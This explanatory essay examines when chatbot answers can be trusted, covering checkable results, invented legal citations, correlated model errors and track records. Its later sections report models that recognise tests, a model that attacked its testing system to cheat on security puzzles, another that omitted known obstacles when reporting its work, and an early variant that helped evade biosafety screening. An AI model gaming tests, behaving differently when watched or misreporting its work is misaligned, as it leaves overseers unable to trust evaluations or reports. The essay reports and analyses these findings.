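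The threshold applies to the chance that "you can wait" is wrong for a particular patient, which depends on how common emergencies are among people with the same symptoms and on what share of those emergencies the chatbot misses. Suppose that 1 in 100 people with some mild symptom has an emergency, and that the chatbot rightly tells everyone else to wait. If it misses half the emergencies, about 0.5 per cent of the people it tells to wait are in danger, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2 per cent, so they should check. If it misses 8 per cent, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in the respiratory test, the figure falls to about 0.08 per cent and acting on the answer is reasonable. Better models can therefore remove the reason for distrust when symptoms are mild, provided that tests confirm the low miss rate in real conversations.

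The improvement is not enough for more worrying symptoms. If 1 in 10 people with a symptom has an emergency, a chatbot that misses only 8 per cent of those emergencies will still be wrong about 0.9 per cent of the people it tells to wait, more than four times the threshold. Someone who is still wheezing after four doses of an inhaler probably has at least a 1 in 10 chance of an emergency, and has reason to call a doctor whichever of the disputed miss rates is correct.

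## Answers that can be checked and answers that cannot

Someone who is still wheezing has to call a doctor because nothing at home will show in time whether the chatbot's advice is right. Other questions are easier to check. A person who has forgotten the combination to a safe can take suggestions from a stranger, or even a known liar, because the door either opens or stays shut. The source's reliability affects only how many attempts it takes, however valuable the contents. The same applies to a chatbot whenever an easy check would expose any mistake, because the size of the possible loss then no longer affects the threshold. Even a chatbot that is right once in a hundred attempts is worth consulting if the effort of each check is less than a hundredth of the value of a right answer.

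The check has to be independent of the chatbot, because whatever caused a mistake may also hide it. It also has to happen before a mistake can do harm. The cook could test the chatbot's answer about warfarin by taking the ibuprofen, but that would mean running the risk the cook wanted to avoid.

### Hard to find, quick to verify

Mathematics has an unusually clear example. A polynomial map turns one point into another by adding and multiplying coordinates. Its Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that different points close together land in different places. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

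In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map in full. With the coordinates renamed x, y and z, its three components are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
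- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who can multiply fractions can check half of the claim. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first component is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The point (0, 0, −1/4) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0), and a map that gives two points the same output isn't reversible. Checking the other half, that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, takes more algebra, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does it with a few lines of code.

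Finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map, but called the verification "extremely quick". Most of Tao's post explains why the example works, but readers can accept that it works without understanding why.

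Because the result can be checked, it also doesn't matter that Alpöge works for the company that sells the model, or what a chatbot says about the result. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had thought of the conjecture before the counterexample, and it replied that no counterexample existed, presumably because its training text was older than the discovery. Someone who relied on that reply would have been wrong, but could have caught the error by doing the arithmetic.

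### Proof checkers and tests

Most proofs are too long to check by hand in a few minutes, but Lean, a program that checks proofs, can do much of this work. A person or a chatbot writes the statement and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Lean checks of the Jacobian counterexample appeared on the day it was announced, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a verification in Isabelle, a similar program.

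A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement is the one that people care about. Suppose someone formalised the Jacobian conjecture and forgot to require that the determinant be non-zero. The map that sends every point to zero has a determinant of zero everywhere and isn't reversible, so Lean would accept it as a counterexample, but to a different and uninteresting conjecture. Ramos and colleagues guarded against a related mistake by also proving that the entries of their formal Jacobian were the right ones for the map. A user therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, or find someone who can. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and it matters most when a chatbot has written both the statement and the proof.

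Tests of ordinary software are less conclusive, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to try. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2023, 2024 and 2000, but the wrong one for 2100. If the chatbot that wrote the program also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, in which case passing the tests shows only that the chatbot was consistent. A user can get a more independent check by adding a few cases with known answers.

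### Invented court cases

Looking up a citation takes a little longer than running a test, but still only minutes. Lawyers have often failed to do it. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata was suing an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that the claim came too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would help, and a brief cited decisions it had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz had searched for the full *Varghese* decision, failed to find it and put it before the court anyway, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

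When Schwartz asked about *Varghese*, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main American legal databases. His firm subscribed to neither, but he knew of free sites where he could have checked. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check, because the same model produces the second answer from a conversation that already contains the first. The question helps only if it brings in new information, for example by prompting the chatbot to search the web and return a page that the user can open.

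Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

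The fall may be smaller than it looks. In May, Charlotin put the rate at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, but the count for the first quarter has since reached 462, so the counts for later quarters will probably rise too as more decisions come to light. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that such counts include only people who were caught and whose courts reported it.

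Typical penalties are modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 entries, and in those from last spring, most got only a warning. Lawyers were involved in 587 entries. Of these, 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. Only 116 entries recorded a professional sanction. Some courts have been harsher. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

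### Why lawyers skipped a check that takes minutes

Schwartz said it had seemed impossible for ChatGPT to make up a case. By this account, Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine" and so assumed, when *Varghese* didn't turn up, that the case was unpublished or hard to access. Castel accepted little of this, since by then the airline's lawyers had also reported that they couldn't find the cases. Still, the account shows how a check can fail even when someone carries it out, because Schwartz searched for the case, correctly found nothing, and went on believing it existed.

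Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment that produced similar behaviour. In a simulation of drone warfare, people sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants, then heard a robot's opinion. Their first judgements were mostly accurate and the robot's opinions were random, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

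Many lawyers never searched for the cases they cited. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (2025), some blame short deadlines or haste, but most often they blame an assistant. Peter LoDuca, who signed the *Mata* brief, had read it for style and relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, for the cases. Trusting a colleague is usually reasonable, but neither lawyer had properly checked the cases, and LoDuca passed on Schwartz's error.

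People can know that chatbots hallucinate and still rely on their answers without checking them. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after being told that they had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do it again and cited more invented cases in the next sentence. In a Boston University study, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they trusted it with mathematics, and others said they were short of time. In another experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on each item reduced their deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it.

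As models improve, lawyers may find it harder to keep up the habit of checking citations. Suppose that 1 citation in 200 is invented and each takes two minutes to look up. A lawyer will spend, on average, more than six hours finding one invented citation, and nearly every lookup will seem a waste of time. But almost one in ten briefs with 20 citations will contain an invented case, so it is well worth taking 40 minutes to check every citation in a brief.

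### Real sources that don't support the claim

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake with what would catch it. A free online lookup exposes an invented case, but only a careful reading shows that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. To learn whether a later court has overturned the decision, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier cases. A concession that needlessly hurts the client may be visible only to a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

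Less visible mistakes may be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer deleted the quotation marks but left the brief's misstatements about the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

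A reader who checks only that a link opens can still accept an invented reference. Mallett (2025), in *ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, reports a test in which ChatGPT wrote six literature reviews on mental health. It invented 35 of the 176 references. Nearly all of those 35 came with a DOI, a code that links to a paper, and 64 per cent of these DOIs led to real papers on unrelated topics.

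Reference sources can also end up containing the error. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to the *Mata* order as an exhibit, and both Westlaw and LexisNexis copied its text into their databases and added links to its citations. They removed the text within a few days.

### Summaries

A summary of a long document is harder to check than a citation, because checking it completely means reading the document, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The study had not involved memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only from having written the paper.

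Illingworth estimates that opening the source of a single figure takes about two minutes, so a reader can check the statements that matter most. Checking a random sample gives limited reassurance, because if one statement in ten is wrong, ten random checks will find no error about 35 per cent of the time. Checking the statements in a summary also will not show what the summary left out.

Illingworth now sees few invented references, but more summaries that claim too much. A 2025 study that Illingworth cites compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, and most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts. For 100 medical articles, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain broad generalisations. To notice an overly broad claim, a reader has to compare the wording of the conclusion with what the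 study measured, which takes more skill than finding a number on a page.

### Forecasts and second opinions

Nobody can check a forecast against the event until it is too late to use it. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. If a chatbot gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good.

A user who can't check an answer directly may ask a second chatbot, but this helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when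 they came from different companies. The two best chatbots available may therefore make especially similar mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of such questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, an answer that both gave would be wrong only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Now suppose the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that in those cases both choose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on will then be wrong 3.4 per cent of the time. That is lower than the 10 per cent error rate of one model alone, but more than eight times the rate for unrelated errors. The second model also exposes only 70 per cent of the first one's errors, less than the 85 per cent that a check needed in the high-stakes example. Disagreement is more informative, because it proves that at least one model is wrong.

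The majority answer of several models isn't necessarily more reliable than one model's answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority probably did worse than the best model partly because weaker models had an equal vote.

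*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured how closely the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini matched on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally good, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15 per cent at a correlation of 0.77, but by 53 per cent at 0.2. The comparison may somewhat overstate the difference between models and humans, because the human figures come from separate work and an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, treating agreement among three chatbots as three independent opinions overstates the evidence.

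### Personal advice

Personal advice is even harder to check, because there may never be an outcome to compare it with. Someone who asks whether to leave a job will see the result of only one choice, and whether that result is good depends partly on what they value.

The user can still check much of what goes into the advice. They can look up the job's notice period in the contract. If the chatbot points out that the new commute would clash with collecting a child from school, the user can see at once whether that is true and how much it matters. A good reason, like the counterexample, can be easy to recognise even when it is hard to think of. Asking a chatbot for considerations is therefore safer than asking for a verdict, since the user can judge each consideration but can't tell how the chatbot weighed them or what it missed.

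### Why novices are least able to check

This works only if the user knows enough to recognise a good reason. Illingworth, as the paper's author, could spot an invented finding, but most people ask for summaries of papers they haven't read. Schwartz had always practised in state courts and, according to the firm's own lawyers, was completely unfamiliar with the federal bankruptcy question. A specialist would have been suspicious of *Varghese* at once. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the decision starts with a claim over one man's death and then moves on to another man who missed an overbooked flight.

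A novice can check whether a case exists as well as an expert can. But the errors further down Hicks's list, which runs from invented cases to weak arguments, take more and more legal knowledge to find, and people who represent themselves often do so because they can't get a lawyer. If better models mainly eliminate invented cases, the remaining errors will be the ones these people are least able to find.

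A chatbot can sometimes make a check easier for a novice. The cook might search a warfarin leaflet for the word "ibuprofen" and miss a warning about "anti-inflammatory painkillers". A chatbot can explain that ibuprofen is one of these, and the cook can then find the warning. This helps much more when the chatbot says that the drugs are dangerous together than when it says that they are safe. A single line in the leaflet confirms the danger, but to confirm that the drugs are safe together, the cook has to be sure that there is no warning under any name, and a pharmacist can judge that much better.

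## Missing or misleading track records

When a user can't check an answer, the best evidence left is how the source has done on similar questions. People trust a pharmacist they have never met partly because pharmacists as a group have a long record, which examiners and regulators monitor. Many people similarly trust a chatbot because it has been right every time they have asked. This is a good reason only if the record contains enough answers from the same system, to the same kind of question, under the same conditions of use.

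### How many right answers are enough

If a share e of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat an error rate as ruled out if it would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest rate not ruled out is the one for which (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n. After n relevant answers without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

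| Right answers in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Fourteen correct answers in a row are enough for the low-stakes example above, where the threshold for acting without checking was 80 per cent. Sixty in a row are still consistent with an error in every 20 answers, though they may feel like proof. The high-stakes example required 99.8 per cent reliability, which takes about 1,500 correct answers in a row to support. Someone who asked one drug question a week would need almost 29 years to collect them. A single error in the record raises the number of answers needed to about 2,400.

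After 60 answers without an error, the true error rate may be far below the 5 per cent bound, but the record alone can't show that. A user with other evidence, such as published tests, can reasonably rely on a shorter record of their own.

The rule also assumes that the user would have noticed any errors. A user who notices only half of them can find no errors in 60 answers from a chatbot that is wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem with medical questions, because bad advice about medicines usually does no visible harm. A user who has followed ten answers about medicines without coming to harm therefore doesn't know that all ten were right.

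Repeating similar questions provides less evidence than asking the same number of different ones. ChatGPT Health gave 128 correct responses to textbook emergencies, but these covered only four emergencies, each in 32 slightly different versions. Counting the responses as 128 separate successes puts the upper bound on the error rate at 2.3 per cent, while counting them as four puts it at 53 per cent.

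### Five ways of judging a source

Few users can collect a record of this size, so they use quicker ways of deciding what to believe. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus examines five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that each works badly on chatbots.

One way readers judge a claim is by the authority of its source, so they believe an established encyclopedia and doubt a disreputable website. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has a model of which words tend to go together but no model of the world they describe. Its output is therefore what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Telling the chatbot to be careful and answer truthfully doesn't help, since the instruction only adds words to the prompt.

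Readers also judge expertise by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually learn some of a field's content while learning to talk like its members. Training on expert prose gives a chatbot an expert's fluency whether or not it gets the physics right, so readers can't infer its knowledge from its style as they usually can with a person.

Readers can sometimes reject a chatbot's claim because its content is implausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label for an idea related to the argument from inductive risk. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong, because the names don't match. When an answer sounds plausible, however, the reader can't tell whether it is a report or a guess. People normally say when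 they are speculating, but Magnus argues that a chatbot's timid or confident wording isn't connected to its claims in this way.

Readers who test a chatbot on what they already know can be misled about whether to trust it on the rest. The test is sensible with an ordinary source, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did, but Magnus found that it could fail with ChatGPT. Only a handful of papers use the label "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", and when Magnus asked about it at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, ChatGPT could give a pretty good answer, but it then produced several paragraphs on how the thesis was related, and these were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk and tested ChatGPT on it would have been satisfied and believed the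 invention that followed. The test would also have helped cause the error, because the earlier exchange became part of the text that ChatGPT was continuing.

Finally, a reader can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, which fits the later evidence that their errors coincide. He also asks why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well should consult a chatbot at all. One reason is that the chatbot may find something easy to verify, like the Jacobian counterexample, but this doesn't justify believing it without checking.

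Magnus concludes, adapting the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust chatbots without a reason they can explain clearly. Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted.

### How much of the argument still holds

The James-Rudner-Douglas thesis example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, which gave such answers throughout 2023. Chatbots can now search the web, and one that found the few papers on the thesis could report where the idea came from instead of inventing an origin.

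Search tools also weaken the argument about authority. Magnus believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, although the website has no more concern for truth than a chatbot has. Presumably the website is believable because it is connected to the shop's stock records. ChatGPT had no comparable connection to anything when it generated assurances that the invented cases in *Mata* were real. A chatbot that opens a page and links to it has such a connection, and the reader can rely on the page's authority after confirming that the page supports the claim.

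Researchers also dispute the claim that language models have no model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on records of Othello games. It became good at suggesting legal moves, and they found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text includes much more than games, so debates about the history of Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play may also influence its answer when someone asks for a move. On this view, the chatbot has at most a model of the board somewhere inside its model of discourse.

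This reply is a large concession, because if a chatbot can have partial models of the things it writes about, then it matters how often those models determine its answers, and only measurement in each subject can show that. Magnus's argument from principle then supports a narrower conclusion, that a chatbot needs a track record before people trust it.

The argument about style has held up better, because a chatbot can state a false claim as fluently as a true one. The argument about testing a chatbot on familiar questions depends on how evenly its abilities are spread across subjects.

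### Success that doesn't transfer

Examinations work for people because human abilities come in clusters. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions, so an examiner can infer a lot about how someone would do on easy questions from a few hard ones. Chatbots' abilities cluster less neatly. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on an ordinary computer. The computer tasks take the model about 40 minutes each, but most people would expect anyone who could solve the mathematics to manage them.

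Scores also vary within a subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's safety, gives the model's scores on several versions of HealthBench, a test that marks answers to health questions against lists of criteria. The model scored 95.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, 64.7 on the version for clinicians' questions and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. Because points are given for meeting criteria, a score of 36.6 doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the answers were wrong. But a patient who had seen only the 95.5 would have learned little from it about how the model handles difficult cases.

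This makes it hard to apply Lange's condition that a question lie within the system's proven domain, because nobody knows exactly where that domain ends. A pharmacist may see drug interactions as one subject, but a pair of drugs discussed on thousands of web pages and a pair that appears in three case reports may be quite different tasks for a chatbot. A user who has asked only about widely discussed pairs has no track record to go on for obscure ones.

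The errors can also be unlike a person's. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Their main examples are programs that classify images. In 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a program then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Such errors also happen with unaltered photographs.

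Rathkopf and Heinrichs use these cases to argue that counting errors isn't enough. Suppose an oncologist judges 950 patients in 1,000 correctly and an AI system judges 990 correctly, and they disagree about whether a particular patient can have chemotherapy. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's view, the AI system's verdict isn't necessarily better supported, because its support also depends on what the errors are like. People can ignore this with human experts because they know roughly what kinds of mistakes other people make, but they have no such background knowledge about an AI system.

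Making 10 errors is better than making 50 when all the errors do about the same harm. But if each of the system's 10 errors did ten times as much harm as one of the oncologist's 50, the system would do twice as much damage overall despite being more accurate. An error count therefore works well for yes-or-no questions where either mistake does similar harm, but poorly when a wrong answer could be almost anything. Radical errors are easier to spot when the user can see the object in question, as with the panda, but a patient can't see the brain tumour that a system mistakes for meningitis.

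Rathkopf and Heinrichs call for careful study of the errors rather than distrust, which they think misapplies a human attitude to machines, just as trust does. But distrust in the sense used here doesn't require any assumptions about a machine's character, and a person would study the errors to find out whether it is warranted.

### The same name for a changed system

Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because engineers may change a system between one conversation and the next. If a chatbot stops giving a terrible answer after public ridicule, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer.

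Companies announce some changes to their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two models on 7 October, about two weeks after their launch, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on 29 October. The models kept their names. Someone who had asked Luna one question a day since its launch would have had about 15 answers before the first update. Even if all were correct, they would rule out only error rates above 18 per cent. Users can't count the changes that a company doesn't announce.

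Updates usually aim at improvement, so a good record with one version is some evidence about the next. But a model can get better overall and worse at one thing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's own summary of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A user who had learned to rely on the older model's reports would have had no warning from the overall result.

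Behaviour also depends on the tools and safeguards used with the model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with the separate programs that screen for biological dangers switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards always refused these requests. A track record therefore applies to a particular version in a particular configuration, and a score earned with a search tool is weaker evidence about the same model without one.

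### Right alone, wrong in conversation

Even a large record from the right system can mislead if testers didn't use the system as its users do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) demonstrates this with an experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

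The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these situations, decide what to do and name the conditions they had considered. Some could consult one of three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

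Part of the loss occurred before the model answered, as the conversations show:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out information the model needed. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would have asked about them.

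The rest of the loss came after the models replied. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but people left about half of those conditions out of their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which only 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7 per cent were relevant, barely better than the models' suggestions as a whole.

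Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This resembles a strange error because nothing a person would notice in the messages explains the different advice. It is less clearly radical, because a person could also mistake such a headache for a migraine. The second user would have been wrong to treat the first user's good experience as evidence that their own message would get good advice.

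Common substitutes for testing with people did not predict how people performed with the models. The models did well on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on those questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

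The experiment gives more reason to doubt chatbots' test scores than to avoid chatbots. People who used a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, so the chatbot left them no worse off than a web search would have on the decision that matters most. They were worse at naming relevant conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants also imagined their symptoms from a written description. Someone with a real headache can notice more about it and has a stronger motive to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in pain.

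Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and by February 2026 much stronger models had replaced all three that they tested. The percentages shouldn't be quoted as the performance of current chatbots. Newer models working alone would probably do better on the scenarios, but the researchers say it is unclear whether this would help people or only widen the gap. A model that asked for missing facts and gave one clear recommendation would remove much of the loss, but the models in CARE-Bench usually failed to ask. Settling the matter requires evidence from people using current chatbots.

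### Models that recognise tests

A test is also a poor guide if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Language models from more than one company sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested.

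OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a recent example. According to the summary that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which already showed many. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found such signs in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Apollo's earlier figures, also reported by Forkast, were 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rise has not been steady.

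These figures count only what the models write down. OpenAI studied models' reasoning about grading and oversight, which it calls metagaming, and warns that this reasoning may not remain visible as training continues. A falling figure could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

In the worst case, good behaviour in a test that the model recognises provides no information. Suppose a model goes through 1,500 tests without misbehaving. If it recognised 41.1 per cent of them, about 880 informative tests remain, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.2 to 0.34 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent, only 150 remain and the bound is 2 per cent. If it recognised all of them, the clean record sets no bound. Recognising a test does not by itself change what a model does, and many models may behave the same way regardless, but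 the tests can't show which ones do.

Apollo drew this conclusion about its own results on GPT-6 Astra. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo said that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what people intend. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult security puzzles and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking the testing system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI notes that this does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covers only two planted targets in an unusual setting.

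Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines records of honesty and restraint much more than records of knowledge. A system can be honest when it detects a test and less honest when it doesn't. But a model that recognises a question about warfarin as an exam question still has to know the answer, although it might take more care over it than it would in a casual conversation. A greater risk for someone asking about warfarin is that they will describe their situation more vaguely than an exam question would.

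### Where public records are enough

Magnus thought it made no sense to give one percentage for how often chatbots are right, and it still doesn't. But developers and outside testers now publish results for named models on specified tasks, based on far more questions than most users could ask and check. A good result on a relevant task is the kind of reason Magnus's maxim requires, one that a user can explain clearly.

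Published figures can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. OpenAI tests for factual errors with conversations in which users of earlier models had reported mistakes, and warns that it expects the resulting error rates to be much higher than in normal use. Someone who took them for everyday rates would distrust the model too much. Other figures are wrong when first published, as with GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores, which OpenAI corrected 19 days after publishing the model's card because it had set up the test incorrectly.

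Public records are enough when a question has a definite answer, the user can include everything relevant in it, and an occasional mistake is tolerable. Examples include mathematics exercises, requests to explain a standard term, and questions about well-documented historical events. If a current model scores 98 per cent on questions like the user's, it comfortably exceeds the 80 per cent needed in the low-stakes example. Public records also help users choose between chatbots, since a test that is too hard or too artificial to predict everyday accuracy may still rank two models correctly.

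Test scores are not enough to justify trust when the user needs 99.8 per cent reliability and the test had a few hundred questions, because a chatbot with a perfect score on 300 questions could still get 1 per cent of answers wrong. They are also not enough for advice that depends on facts the user may forget to mention, or for assurances about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it.

A record good enough for the warfarin question would cover about 1,500 varied questions about drug interactions, worded by patients. Pharmacists would have marked the answers from the current version of the chatbot and found no serious errors. Ibuprofen and warfarin are so common that the test would probably include the pair. The same record would reassure someone taking a rare medicine less, because few of the answers would be about anything like it.

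## What a chatbot says about its own answers

A chatbot often comments on its own answer by stating how sure it is, giving reasons, or reporting what it did, such as reading the latest guidance. A person would give weight to the same comments from a pharmacist, partly because pharmacists who are often confidently wrong get found out. A chatbot's comment comes from the same model as its answer, so it supports the answer only if it tends to differ when the answer is wrong.

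### When stated confidence is worth having

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It states 90 per cent confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 60 per cent confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, although 22 of its answers are wrong.

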